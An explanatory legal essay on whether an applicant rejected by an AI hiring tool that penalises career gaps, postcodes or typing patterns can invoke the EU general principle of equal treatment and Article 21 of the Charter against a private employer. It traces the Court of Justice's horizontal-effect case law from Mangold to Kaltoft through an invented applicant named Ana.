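# The EU general principle of equal treatment and proxy discrimination by AI hiring tools

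## Background: the EU rules on equal treatment and how a screening tool decides

The general principle of equal treatment is an unwritten rule of European Union law. Those bound by it may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives the final interpretation of EU law, developed the principle as a check on the EU's own institutions and on the Member States. In a line of employment cases since 2005, it has also allowed private parties to rely on the principle against each other. Lawyers call this horizontal effect, as opposed to vertical effect, which concerns the relation between a person and the state.

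Employers have begun to use screening tools for the first round of hiring, to score, rank or filter job applicants before or instead of a human decision. The EU's employment discrimination laws list six characteristics, including sex and age, but a tool can mark an applicant down for an unlisted feature, such as a gap in the CV, a postcode or a way of typing. That feature is sometimes a proxy, meaning that it stands in for a listed characteristic because the two tend to go together, and sometimes stands in for no identifiable characteristic at all. Whether the general principle could help the rejected applicant in either situation is disputed, and the case law so far is mostly discouraging.

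### Which rules exist, and whom they bind

The Treaties rank highest, and a few of their articles contain a complete prohibition that a person can rely on directly in court. Article 157 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) guarantees men and women equal pay for equal work. Article 45 forbids nationality discrimination between workers from the Member States. Muir's *The Essence of the Fundamental Right to Equal Treatment* (2019) traces how the Court extended both articles to private employers, Article 157 in *Defrenne II* (1976) and Article 45 in *Angonese* (2000). Neither helps much when an applicant is refused an interview and suspects discrimination on a ground such as sex or age, because Article 157 covers pay and Article 45 protects EU citizens who move between countries.

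Article 19 TFEU gives applicants no rights themselves, but lets the EU legislate against discrimination on six grounds: sex, race or ethnicity, age, disability, sexual orientation, and religion or belief. Under the European Union's consolidated text (2016), the Council, where the national governments sit, must act unanimously and with the European Parliament's consent. Unanimity is hard to get. The European Commission proposed a further directive on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in 2008, and the Academy of European Law's *EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, a list of legal materials, still had it under "Proposals" in January 2026.

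The general principle of equal treatment has the same rank as the Treaties but is unwritten. The founding treaty contained no catalogue of fundamental rights, so the Court drew one from the constitutional traditions of the Member States and from the human rights treaties they had signed. Muir gives *Arcelor* (2008) as a full example of how the Court applies the principle. EU law required steel plants to join the emissions trading scheme but left out the aluminium and plastics industries. The Court asked whether the industries were comparable in light of the law's purpose, then whether the law treated them differently, and finally whether the difference was justified. It found that they were comparable and treated differently, but that the difference was justified. The case did not involve sex, age or religion. In this broad form the principle protects against arbitrary rules of any kind,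 and the Court regards the prohibitions of sex, age and religious discrimination as more specific expressions of it.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union put much of this into writing, and since 2009 it has had the same legal value as the Treaties. Article 20 reads in full "Everyone is equal before the law" and corresponds to the general principle. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists. The list adds language, property, birth, colour, political and other opinions, genetic features, social origin and membership of a national minority to the six grounds in Article 19 TFEU. Article 23 requires equality between women and men in all areas, including employment.

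The words "such as" seem to leave the list of grounds open, but the Charter binds only certain bodies. Article 51, in the European Union's official text of the Charter (2016), addresses it to the EU's institutions, and to Member States "only when they are implementing Union law". It does not mention private employers. According to the official Explanations, as given on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* page, Article 21 does not lay down a "sweeping ban of discrimination". The Explanations are not law themselves, but courts must take them into account. The Charter and the general principles bind Member States only within what lawyers call the scope of EU law, so a claim outside that scope cannot rely on either.

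EU legislation, mostly regulations and directives, ranks below the Treaties and the Charter. Article 288 TFEU, in the European Union's consolidated text (2012), makes a regulation binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every Member State. Companies must therefore obey the General Data Protection Regulation without any national parliament having to enact it. A directive binds each Member State to which it is addressed, but only "as to the result to be achieved". The state chooses the form and methods, which in practice means passing or amending a statute of its own.

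The EU's main rules against discrimination in employment are directives, which makes it harder to sue a private company under them. In *Marshall* (1986), the Court held that because the Treaty makes a directive binding only on the states it addresses, a directive "may not of itself impose obligations on an individual", and for this purpose a company counts as an individual. *Faccini Dori* (1994) added that letting one private party enforce a directive against another would allow the EU to create immediate duties for individuals in fields where it has no power to adopt regulations. *From Van Duyn to Mangold via Marshall*, an article on this case law, records sustained academic criticism of the reasoning, but the rule still stands.

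A private employer's obligations normally come from the national statute that implements the directive. National courts must interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as they can. If the wording leaves no room for this, a court must set the national provision aside in a case against a public body (disapplication). In a case against a private company, the directive alone cannot have this effect, as *The Range and Power of the Right to an Effective Remedy* (2025) restates in a comment on a Polish dismissal case. The applicant then needs a higher-ranking rule that does bind the company, and the general principle of equal treatment is such a rule.

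### The listed grounds and the two kinds of discrimination

Three EU directives govern hiring. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers race, *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers four further characteristics, and *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers sex. All three apply in the private sector and expressly cover "selection criteria and recruitment conditions", so they apply to shortlisting.

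| Directive | Listed grounds | Exceptions that can excuse direct discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Genuine occupational requirement |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Genuine occupational requirement; special rules for organisations with a religious ethos; proportionate differences by age |
| 2006/54 | Sex, including less favourable treatment of a woman related to pregnancy or maternity leave | Genuine occupational requirement |

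Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, on a listed ground, than another person in a comparable situation. A company that announces it will not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin discriminates directly. It cannot defend itself by showing that the policy saves money or pleases customers. It needs one of the exceptions in the table, and that exception must exist in national law. The general exception is for occupational requirements. The job itself must call for the characteristic, the objective must be legitimate and the requirement must be proportionate. Age differs from the other grounds because Member States may also allow differences in treatment by age for legitimate aims such as employment policy. The directive's examples include minimum professional experience and a maximum recruitment age that leaves a reasonable working life before retirement.

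Indirect discrimination can arise when a rule or practice that is neutral on its face would put people with a listed characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The defence is much wider than for direct discrimination, because the employer can rely on any legitimate aim, provided the means are appropriate and necessary. Intention makes no difference. *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, a primer for computer scientists (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024), notes that an organisation remains responsible even if it can prove it did not know that its AI system discriminated.

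The same primer describes a case that shows the steps, although it involves insurance and no AI. In 2014 a Dutch company, Dazure, asked the national equality authority whether it could set life insurance premiums partly by postcode. Postcode predicted income, and people on low incomes die earlier. The authority ruled out direct discrimination, because the insurer asked for a postcode and not for ethnicity. It found a disadvantage, however, because both postcode and low income correlate with an immigrant background in the Netherlands, so people with that background paid more on average. The authority accepted this disadvantage as justified and let Dazure go ahead, because two academic experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy well and it saw no equally practical alternative. It could do nothing for people who paid more simply because their neighbourhood was poor, since Dutch equal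 treatment legislation did not prohibit discrimination by income.

An unlisted ground is a characteristic that the three directives do not name, even if Article 21 of the Charter does. Income and nationality are examples. The two directives of 2000 expressly exclude nationality, which has its own rules in the Treaties. Because the directives set only a minimum, Member States can add grounds, and many have. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, French law covers economic vulnerability and expressing oneself in a language other than French, and Austrian law covers parenthood and social standing. The same applicant may therefore have an ordinary statutory claim in one Member State but not in another.

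### From application to shortlist

A job application usually consists of a CV, a completed form, and perhaps a test or a recorded interview. The software first turns this material into features, which are items a computer can count or compare, such as years in the last job, months between jobs, type of degree and postcode. An online form can also collect data that the applicant did not enter, such as their browser and typing speed.

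A model then turns the features into a score. The simplest model uses a list of weights, adding points for each year of experience, for example, and subtracting points for a missing certificate. The employer or software vendor can set the weights by hand, or a learning algorithm can derive them from old records by giving credit to features associated with past hires or good appraisals. More complex models cannot be reduced to such a list because the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so the same item may count against one applicant and hardly matter for another. Some newer tools give the whole CV to a language model and ask for a rating.

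Any lawsuit will raise the question of how much a given feature lowered a given person's score, and the tool's design determines how to answer it. If the tool uses a list of weights, anyone who has the list can find the answer there. With the other designs, someone has to change the feature, keep everything else the same, score the application again and compare the two scores.

In the last step, the employer sets a minimum score or a number of places, and a recruiter opens the applications above the line. Applicants below it may get a rejection e-mail without anyone having read their applications. A characteristic such as sex can still affect the outcome after it is deleted from the inputs, because other features can correlate with it. *Non-discrimination and equality*, guidance from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), mentions cases in which machine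 learning used to identify candidates led to discriminatory outcomes, and suggests regular audits of results.

### Ana's application

Take an invented case. A private company advertises a post and receives 1,000 applications, 400 from women and 600 from men. Its screening tool ranks them all. One of the features is a career gap, a period without paid work on the CV, and the tool takes points off for it. The invitations to interview come out like this:

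| Group | Applicants | Invited | Share invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a career gap | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Men with a career gap | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Women without a gap | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Men without a gap | 500 | 60 | 12% |

The tool does not use applicants' sex as an input. Some postcodes also lower scores, as does a particular combination of browser and typing data that nobody, including the company, can interpret.

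Ana is one of the 200 women with a gap. She scores 66 against a cut-off of 70, and the gap lowered her score by 5 points. A real applicant would seldom have these figures on the day of the rejection, and getting them is a separate problem.

If Ana sues, her claim has to get past these questions:

1. Which rule binds the company? A directive alone does not, so unless national law gives her what she needs, she must show that the general principle or the Charter has horizontal effect here.
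2. Does the principle cover a career gap, a postcode or a typing pattern at all, when no list names them?
3. Is the dispute within the scope of EU law, and does the use of hiring software help to bring it there?
4. How did these features come to lower scores, and what have audits of real tools found?
5. Is marking down a career gap direct discrimination on grounds of sex? That depends on whether the gap has what the Court calls an inextricable link with sex, close enough for the law to treat the two as equivalent.
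6. If it is not direct, is it indirect discrimination, and can the company justify it? And what becomes of the people behind the typing pattern, who share no characteristic that anyone has a word for?
7. What must Ana prove before the burden passes to the company? She needs a prima facie case, facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and most of those facts sit on the company's or the vendor's computers.
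8. Did the discrimination cause her rejection, who answers for it, the company or the vendor, and what can a court award her?

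## How the principle came to bind private employers

Ana needs a higher-ranking rule that binds a private company, and the Treaty articles on equal pay and free movement are too narrow to help her. The Court of Justice worked out its position on other rights at work in eight main cases between 2005 and 2024. Only one of them, *Egenberger*, concerned a rejected applicant, and in all eight the claimant's obstacle was a provision of national law.

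### Age: *Mangold* and *Kücükdeveci*

The line of cases begins with *Mangold*, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 22 November 2005* (2005). In June 2003 Rüdiger Helm, a German lawyer, hired Werner Mangold, who was 56, for eight months. German law normally allowed a fixed term only for an objective reason or for at most two years. These conditions did not apply to older workers, and parliament had temporarily lowered the qualifying age from 58 to 52. The exemption was the contract's only stated basis for the fixed term, and Mr Mangold challenged it. The German government called the dispute contrived because Mr Helm had publicly argued the same point as his employee. The Court took the case anyway because the two men had actually carried out the contract.

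The Court accepted that Germany wanted to get unemployed older people back into work. But the rule covered everyone over 52, unemployed or not, and employers could keep them on fixed-term contracts until retirement. Under Directive 2000/78, that was unjustified age discrimination. However, Germany had until December 2006 to implement the directive, and a directive does not bind a private employer in any case. The Court replied that the prohibition comes from international instruments and the constitutional traditions common to the Member States, not from the directive. These make non-discrimination on grounds of age a general principle of EU law, which applies even before a directive's deadline has passed. The German court therefore had to set the conflicting provision aside. The Court did not explain why the principle should apply against Mr Helm as well as against the German state.

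The Court then decided five more age cases without returning to the contested paragraphs, and *Mangold* began to look like an exception (de Mol, 2010). The Court ended that doubt in *Kücükdeveci*. Seda Kücükdeveci joined Swedex, a private company, at 18 and lost her job ten years later. German notice periods grow with length of service, but the Civil Code ignored any service before the age of 25. Her ten years counted as three, and she got one month's notice instead of four. The government's aim was to give employers flexibility with younger workers, who can find new jobs more easily. The Court pointed out that the rule did not fit this aim, because it affected anyone who had started young, whatever their age at dismissal.

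This time the deadline for Directive 2000/78 had passed, and the Court chose its words more carefully. On this wording, a national court must enforce the ban on age discrimination "as given expression in Directive 2000/78". The judgment also cited Article 21 of the Charter, which had become binding seven weeks earlier. The national court must itself disapply any conflicting national provision, and it may do so without first asking the Court of Justice or its country's constitutional court.

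### A right that is "sufficient in itself"

The Court did not extend this effect to every Charter right. *Association de médiation sociale* (2014) concerned Article 27, on workers' right to information and consultation. French law excluded people on certain subsidised contracts from the headcount that decides whether an employer must accept staff representatives, which put a Marseille association below the threshold. The exclusion breached a directive, but the employer was private, and the Court refused to let the union use Article 27 to have the French provision set aside. Article 27 guarantees consultation only in the cases and under the conditions that EU and national law provide, so the article alone does not define an employer's duties. The Court said the prohibition of age discrimination was different because it is "sufficient in itself" to give individuals a right that they can invoke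 as such.

The Court has used this test ever since. A provision passes if it is mandatory and unconditional, so that a judge can apply it without further legislation. UK Human Rights Blog's *Does the EU Rights Charter apply to private disputes?* (2014) called the distinction arbitrary and said it did nothing to clarify how the Charter relates to the rest of EU law. The losing union could only seek damages from the French state for its faulty legislation.

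In *Dansk Industri (DI)* (2016), the Court of Justice returned to age discrimination and applied the doctrine to an employer that had obeyed a clear statute. Ajos, a Danish company, dismissed Karsten Rasmussen when he was 60, after 25 years' service. He would have received a severance allowance of three months' pay, but Danish law withheld it from anyone entitled to a pension from an employer's scheme they had joined before 50. Mr Rasmussen went to work for another firm instead of retiring. The Court had already held, in a case against a public employer, that this exclusion breached Directive 2000/78. It now held that the general principle led to the same result between private parties, and that the Danish courts had to reinterpret the provision or disapply it.

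*Egenberger* (2018) is the case closest to Ana's. A body belonging to the Protestant church in Germany advertised a job that consisted mainly of writing a report on how Germany was carrying out the UN convention against racial discrimination. Applicants had to belong to a church. Vera Egenberger belonged to none and was not hired. *The Direct Horizontal Effect of EU Fundamental Rights* (Colombi Ciacchi, 2019) reports that the labour court awarded her €1,957.73 and that she appealed because she wanted much more. Her obstacle was a clause of the German equal treatment act that allowed religious requirements by reference to the church's own view of itself. The Court of Justice held that the job must objectively call for the requirement and that a court must be able to check this. If the German courts could not read the clause in that way, they had to disapply it, because Article 21(1) of the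 Charter is sufficient in itself to create a right that private parties can rely on against each other in a field covered by EU law. The Court said the same of Article 47, the right to an effective remedy.

The Advocate General, the independent adviser who gives the Court an opinion before judgment, had recommended the opposite in that case, and would have left Ms Egenberger to seek damages from Germany. The Court disagreed, and went further than it needed to by saying that Article 21 is in principle no different from the Treaty articles against discrimination, even where the discrimination comes from a contract between individuals.

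### Paid leave, Good Friday and a dismissal without reasons

*Bauer* (2018) applied the test outside discrimination law. It joined two German cases in which widows claimed payment for annual leave their husbands had not taken before they died, one from a city and the other from a private employer. Under German law, the entitlement ended when the worker died. The Working Time Directive required payment, but only the widow suing the city could rely directly on a directive. In the case against the private employer, the Court applied Article 31(2) of the Charter, which gives every worker the right to paid annual leave. Legislation may be needed to set the number of days, but the right exists without it, so the article passed the test that Article 27 had failed. The employer had to pay the widow.

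*Cresco Investigation* (2019) concerned an Austrian law that made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of four churches, who received extra pay if they worked that day. Markus Achatzi, who worked for a private detective agency and belonged to none of the four, claimed the extra pay, about €109. The Court found that the law discriminated directly on grounds of religion. Until Austria changed it, private employers had to give the holiday to any employee who asked in advance, and to pay extra if they refused and the employee worked.

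In *K.L. v X* (2024), a Polish employer ended a fixed-term contract early without giving reasons. Polish law required written reasons for dismissing permanent staff but not fixed-term staff. This difference breached the EU framework agreement on fixed-term work, which a directive had put into force. Because the employer was private, the worker could not rely on the directive alone. The Court set Article 21 aside as irrelevant, which bears on which characteristics the principle covers, and relied on Article 47. A worker who is given no reasons must sue to find out whether suing makes sense, and that restricts access to a court. The Polish court therefore had to disapply the national rule as far as necessary to give Article 47 its full effect.

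The Court had now confirmed horizontal effect for three provisions of the Charter: Article 21(1), Article 31(2) and Article 47. Article 20, the written form of the general principle of equal treatment, was not among them. Its wording is unconditional enough for horizontal effect, but it guarantees equality "before the law", and a company's choice between applicants is not a law. The Court has not ruled on whether Article 20 has horizontal effect.

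### Trigger and yardstick

Each of these cases involves a directive, which can serve two purposes. First, it can bring the dispute within the scope of EU law, because a state that legislates in a field covered by a directive is implementing EU law, and the Charter and the general principles then apply. Second, it can supply the detail a judge needs to decide whether somebody has infringed the higher-ranking right. This second use makes sense only if the directive spells out that same right, as Directive 2000/78 does for the prohibition of age discrimination.

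| Case | Right with horizontal effect | Trigger | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mangold* | General principle, age | Directive 1999/70 on fixed-term work | Directive 2000/78 |
| *Kücükdeveci*, *Dansk Industri* | General principle, age | Directive 2000/78 | Directive 2000/78 |
| *Egenberger*, *Cresco* | Article 21, religion | Directive 2000/78 | Directive 2000/78 |
| *Bauer* | Article 31(2), paid leave | Working Time Directive | Working Time Directive |
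| *K.L. v X* | Article 47, effective remedy | Directive 1999/70 on fixed-term work | Article 47 itself |

The principle applied in *Mangold* because the German rule implemented the directive on fixed-term work, which brought it within EU law even though the deadline for implementing Directive 2000/78 had not passed. In *Bartsch* (2008), another German age case from before that deadline, no other directive provided such a link, so the claim failed, although the Court confirmed that the principle existed.

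In *K.L. v X*, the Court considered separately whether the lack of reasons for the dismissal hindered access to a court. The directive on fixed-term work is not a detailed version of Article 47, and the Court did not treat a breach of the directive as a breach of that article.

For Ana's career gap, Directive 2006/54 on sex discrimination could both bring the case within EU law and supply the standard for judging it. For the postcode and the typing pattern, she would need some other EU rule to bring the case within EU law, and would then have to persuade a judge to apply the general principle without a directive to give it content. *K.L. v X* helps her a little, because the Court applied a Charter right directly once an unrelated directive had brought the case within EU law. But that right, Article 47, has a long case law on what a fair chance to sue requires. *Dansk Industri* is worse for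 her, because the Court held that the principle against age discrimination could apply only if the situation also fell within the prohibition laid down by Directive 2000/78.

### Setting a rule aside and creating a duty

Schiek (2010), in *Constitutional Principles and Horizontal Effect*, distinguishes two ways a court might use EU law in a private dispute. It might refuse to apply a national provision and decide the case on the national law that remains (the exclusionary effect), or it might fill a gap in national law with a duty from EU law (the substitutive effect). Schiek reads *Kücükdeveci* as allowing only the exclusionary effect.

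In Ms Kücükdeveci's case, the Düsseldorf regional labour court struck out the sentence that excluded service before age 25. The sentence before it, which sets notice by length of service, still applied and gave her four months' notice. The court did not need an EU rule setting a four-month notice period, and none exists. Two German academics objected that the court should have sent the case to the Constitutional Court so that it could wait for parliament to write a new rule. Schiek responds by citing the Court of Justice's equal pay cases, in which the disadvantaged group gets the withheld benefit until the legislature adopts a new rule. The legislature remains free to take the benefit away from everybody.

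In *Cresco* the two effects are hard to tell apart. Austrian law did not require the detective agency to give Mr Achatzi a holiday. The result can be described as exclusion, because a judge who ignores the condition of church membership is left with a holiday for everyone, but for the agency it was a new duty that cost money. The duty was manageable because the law already defined the benefit in detail and one group already received it. In 2019 the Austrian parliament abolished the special holiday and instead gave employees the right to choose the date of one day of their ordinary leave, a response that Schiek's account allows.

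Ana would likewise have to identify the national rule she wants set aside. If she complains of sex discrimination, the national act implementing Directive 2006/54 already gives her a claim, and she needs the higher-ranking principle only where that act is defective. The act might contain an exception wider than the directive allows, as the German act did for churches, or limit claims in a way the directive does not permit. The court could then disregard that provision and grant her a remedy under the rest of the act. The Court has done this between private parties for age and religion, but de Mol argues that the reasoning extends to all the grounds in the directives, including sex.

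With the typing pattern there is probably no such provision for a court to disapply. No statute told the company to score typing speed or gave it special permission to do so. The company relied on an employer's ordinary freedom to choose whom to hire, which holds wherever nothing prohibits the choice. The nearest provision a court could disapply is the list of grounds in the equality act. If it disapplied the list and kept the rest, the act would ban all less favourable treatment of applicants. Every shortlist treats some applicants less favourably than others, so the court would have to invent the limits itself. In *Cresco* the judge removed one condition and was left with a working rule. Here he would have to write most of the rule, which looks like substitution.

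A better argument for her starts from the Treaty cases. In *Angonese* (2000), a bank in Bolzano accepted only a certificate issued in that province as proof that job applicants were bilingual. No Italian statute required this. An applicant challenged the bank's criterion under what is now Article 45 TFEU, asking the Italian court to declare it void and award damages for his lost chance. The Court of Justice held that the criterion breached the Treaty. If Article 21 of the Charter is no different in principle from the Treaty prohibitions, as the Court said in *Egenberger*, then an applicant should be able to challenge a private screening criterion in the same way, even when there is no national provision to set aside.

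De Mol left open in 2010 whether a claimant could challenge private behaviour directly under a general principle, and the question is still unsettled. The sentence in *Egenberger* strongly supports such a challenge, but the claimant there could rely on a German statute that prohibited religious discrimination in hiring and provided for compensation, so the Court did not have to decide what would happen without one. Even if a claimant could rely on Article 21 directly, it would only make the criterion unlawful. The action itself, such as a claim in tort or for misconduct in pre-contractual dealings, would normally have to come from national law. It is also unclear whether Article 21 prohibits selecting applicants by typing pattern at all, and the Court declined to extend the general principle to obesity in *Kaltoft* (2014).

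### Legal certainty, the legislature and Article 51

Employers can object that they followed the statute and still lost. Mr Helm found that a term of his contract was invalid, and Swedex owed a longer notice period than the Civil Code laid down. De Mol concedes that these duties formally come from national law, since another national provision revives when the offending one is set aside, but insists that nothing would have revived without the principle. EU law also has a principle of legal certainty, under which rules that burden individuals should be clear and their application predictable, and an unwritten principle is hard to reconcile with it. Advocate General Ján Mazák placed such principles in the "Platonic heaven of law". The problem is worse for age, because the directive lets governments justify many differences of treatment by age, and an employer can seldom guess which statutes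 will survive.

In *Dansk Industri*, the Danish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could weigh legal certainty against the principle and release Ajos, the employer, from liability. The Court said no. Its interpretation of EU law explains what the law has meant since it came into force, so it also applies to older disputes, except in truly exceptional circumstances. A national court cannot rely on an employer's legitimate expectations to deny the benefit of the ruling to the person who brought the case, even if the employee could sue the state for damages instead. Maciejewski and Theilen, in *Temporal Aspects of the Interaction between National Law and EU Law*, think the ruling is unsatisfactory and inconsistent with the Court's earlier case law because it disregards legitimate expectations.

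Their objection has some force for an employer such as Ajos, which did what a clear statute allowed. It would have less for a company that chose its own screening criteria, since the company could not point to a statute that allowed them. But the company could say that it had checked the list of prohibited grounds and typing speed was not on it, and that an unwritten duty is worse than one that contradicts a statute.

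De Mol's other main criticism is that a free-standing general principle could override choices made by the EU legislature. The legislature chose a directive, which meant that private employers' duties would come from national law. It also prohibited race discrimination in housing, health care and education but confined the rules on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation to employment. De Mol also finds it odd for the Court to claim that it is not applying Directive 2000/78 when it takes the content of the principle from that directive. Six years later, in *Dansk Industri*, the Court partly answered these criticisms by tying the principle to situations that fall within the directive. As a result, the principle strengthens rights that the legislature has already granted but does little for people whom the legislature left out.

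There were also doubts about the principle's origin. Schiek reports that only the Finnish and Portuguese constitutions contained a rule on age discrimination, which is a weak basis for a common tradition. The Charter has provided a written basis since 2009, but Article 51 addresses the Charter to EU institutions and Member States. Schiek thought in 2010 that giving a Charter provision its own effect between private parties might contradict Article 51, and that *Kücükdeveci* had avoided this by working through the directive.

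Since *Bauer* (2018), private employers can no longer rely on Article 51 alone to argue that the Charter does not bind them. The Court noted that Article 51 lists the public bodies bound by the Charter but does not deal with private individuals, and it declined to read that omission as a general exclusion. It also reasoned that some rights by their nature imply a duty for someone else. A right to paid leave, for example, means little unless the employer has to grant it. The Court's reading of Article 51 is possible but not compelling, because a list of two addressees would more naturally mean that there are no others.

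### How national courts have responded

This depends on national judges, who must disapply conflicting national law and who come from different legal traditions. Italian and French courts have long applied constitutional rights directly to employment relationships, according to Colombi Ciacchi. German labour courts did the same from 1954 until 1985, when they adopted the Constitutional Court's view that these rights should only influence how judges interpret private law.

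The first serious challenge to *Mangold* also came in Germany. Honeywell had employed an older worker on a series of fixed-term contracts, the last of which relied on the same age rule. The Federal Labour Court followed *Mangold*, refused to apply the rule and held that the worker had a permanent job. Honeywell complained to the Constitutional Court that the Court of Justice had acted *ultra vires*, or outside the powers that the Member States had given the EU. In July 2010 the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint, with one judge dissenting. It would disregard an EU ruling only if the excess of power was manifest and shifted the balance of powers significantly against the Member States, and only after the Court of Justice had had a chance to address the point. Schiek notes that the six judges in the majority saw *Mangold* as merely adding one more effect to those that directives already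 had.

Ajos lost the argument on legal certainty at the Court of Justice but won in the Danish Supreme Court (*Judgment of the Supreme Court*, 2016). The judges first decided that they could not interpret the severance provision in line with the directive, because the provision's wording, its drafting history and a series of precedents all conflicted with that reading. Eight of the nine then acknowledged what the Court of Justice required and declined to do it. They held that Denmark's act of accession does not allow an unwritten principle, without a basis in a specific Treaty article, to override a Danish statute in a dispute between private parties, and that a court that disapplied the statute would exceed its powers. The ninth judge would have followed the Court of Justice. The case became a matter of public interest in Denmark (Krunke and Klinge, 2018).

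*Egenberger* led to a milder disagreement. In October 2018 the Federal Labour Court followed the Court of Justice, disapplied part of the church clause and awarded Ms Egenberger €3,915.46, twice the original sum. When the church employer took the case to the Constitutional Court, Colombi Ciacchi wondered whether a new constitutional conflict would follow. On 29 September 2025, thirteen years after Ms Egenberger applied for the job, the Constitutional Court overturned the award and sent the case back, because the labour court had given too little weight to the church's right to run its own affairs. But it did not declare the European ruling *ultra vires*. It accepted that German courts must apply the Court of Justice's standard, adjusted its own test for church jobs accordingly, and objected to how the labour court had used the discretion that standard leaves. The order left the horizontal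 effect of Article 21 intact.

The Court of Justice has since addressed national courts' refusals to follow its rulings in general terms, in *Commission v Poland*, decided on 18 December 2025. The case concerned two decisions in which the Polish Constitutional Court had rejected EU rulings on judicial independence. According to the Court's summary, no national court, including a constitutional or supreme court, may refuse to follow a ruling on the ground that the Court exceeded its powers or disregarded national identity. A national court with such doubts must refer the question to the Court of Justice and accept the answer. Poland had conceded every point by the end of the case, so nobody defended the opposing position through to the end.

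The Danish judges relied on Denmark's act of accession, but the judgment against Poland leaves little room for that argument either, since a state cannot rely on its own law, even its constitution, to avoid applying EU law. However, an applicant cannot appeal from a national supreme court to the Court of Justice. If a supreme court ruled against Ana as the Danish court ruled against Mr Rasmussen's estate, she would have to seek damages from the state or hope that the European Commission took the state to court, as it did Poland.

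## Whether the principle covers grounds that no list names

Even if a court agreed that Ana could challenge a private company's screening criteria directly under EU law, she would need a rule that forbids those criteria, and no directive names a postcode or a typing pattern. The argument for covering them is that the general principle requires equal treatment of comparable situations, whatever the reason for the difference. On this view, the prohibitions of sex, age and religious discrimination are applications of that principle. The grounds named in Article 21 of the Charter are only examples, because it prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. Since applicants can already rely on some of these prohibitions against private employers, they should also be able to rely on the principle against any other arbitrary ground.

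The premises are fairly sound individually. The Court applied the principle to steel and aluminium producers in *Arcelor*. In *Wolfgang Glatzel contre Freistaat Bayern* (2014), a case about driving licences, it called the prohibition in Article 21(1) a particular expression of the general principle in Article 20. The conclusion is the weak point, because what is true of a specific prohibition need not be true of the general rule behind it. A judge applying a ban on age discrimination has a definite question to answer, whether age was the reason for the treatment, while a judge applying the general rule asks only whether there was a good enough reason. The Court has also twice refused to add a ground when a national court asked it to.

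### Sickness and obesity

Sonia Chacón Navas worked for Eurest, a catering company, and had been on sick leave for about eight months when it dismissed her in May 2004. Eurest gave no reasons, admitted that the dismissal was unlawful and offered compensation. She wanted her job back, but Spanish law guaranteed reinstatement only if the dismissal was void, for example because it was discriminatory. The Madrid court asked whether sickness counted as a disability under Directive 2000/78 and, if not, whether it could be added to the grounds listed in the directive.

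In *Sonia Chacón Navas v Eurest Colectividades SA* (2006), the Court of Justice held that sickness as such is neither a disability under Directive 2000/78 nor an additional protected ground. The legislature had chosen the word "disability", which the Court took to mean a limitation that hinders someone's working life and will probably last a long time. No Treaty article prohibited discrimination because of sickness. What is now Article 19 TFEU only gives the EU power to legislate, and since it does not mention sickness, the Council could not even use it to ban such discrimination. The Court accepted that a general principle of non-discrimination binds Member States within the scope of EU law, but held that this did not allow judges to extend the directive "by analogy" beyond the grounds that it lists exhaustively.

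That reasoning leaves open what the general principle covers when a claimant relies on that principle alone. The Madrid court had asked about adding to the directive, and the Court refused to extend the directive. The point about Article 19 is also limited, because *Arcelor* concerned a difference between industries, which Article 19 does not mention either. The principle applied there because EU legislation already governed the matter.

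*Kaltoft* dealt with the principle more directly. Karsten Kaltoft looked after children in his home for the Danish municipality of Billund for about 15 years, and was obese throughout. The municipality paid for fitness training for a year, and its head of childminders later made unannounced visits to ask about his weight. When the number of children fell in 2010, he was the only childminder to lose his job. Both sides agreed that his obesity came up at the dismissal meeting, but disagreed about how much it had influenced the decision.

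His union sued, and the Danish court asked whether EU law contains a general prohibition of discrimination on grounds of obesity. In *Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)* (2014), the Court of Justice repeated its reasoning about Article 19 and the directive. It added that nothing in the file suggested that a dismissal for obesity as such fell within the scope of EU law, so the Charter did not apply either. It concluded that EU law lays down no general principle against discrimination on grounds of obesity as such in employment. Billund was a public employer, so the claim did not depend on horizontal effect. An applicant suing a private company would also have to show that the principle applies between private parties.

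The words "as such" meant that Mr Kaltoft could still win as a disabled person. According to Judging the Charter's summary of *Kaltoft*, obesity is not in itself a disability, but it can amount to one if it causes a long-term limitation that hinders a person from working on an equal basis with others. The Danish court had to decide whether it did so in his case. An applicant whose career gap came from a long illness could try the same argument.

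### The words "such as"

Mr Kaltoft had a better text to rely on than Ms Chacón Navas because the Charter had since become binding. FRA's *CJEU* (2014), a page from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reproduces Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen's analysis of it. He accepted that the words "such as" in Article 21, taken on their own, might support a general principle covering grounds the article does not name. His examples were appearance or size, temperament or character, and class or status, some of which are close to what hiring software is meant to measure.

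He rejected the argument because of the limits on the EU's powers. The Treaties and the Charter itself forbid using the Charter to extend those powers. The Charter binds a Member State only when a specific national provision falls within the scope of a specific EU provision, and Mr Kaltoft could point only to the labour market in general. According to the official Explanations, Article 21 does not alter the powers that Article 19 TFEU grants. Every EU act against discrimination also names particular grounds in particular fields.

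Mr Kaltoft had cited open-ended equality clauses in the Estonian, Dutch, Polish, Finnish and Swedish constitutions. Jääskinen replied that provisions common to a handful of Member States could not create a general principle for grounds that, unlike age, are specified in neither the Treaties nor EU legislation. This is hard to reconcile with *Mangold*, which relied on common constitutional traditions when, by Schiek's count, only two constitutions had a rule on age. The real difference between age and obesity seems to be that the EU legislature had already acted on age. If so, the unwritten principle mostly follows the written lists, and the open wording of Article 21 makes little difference to it.

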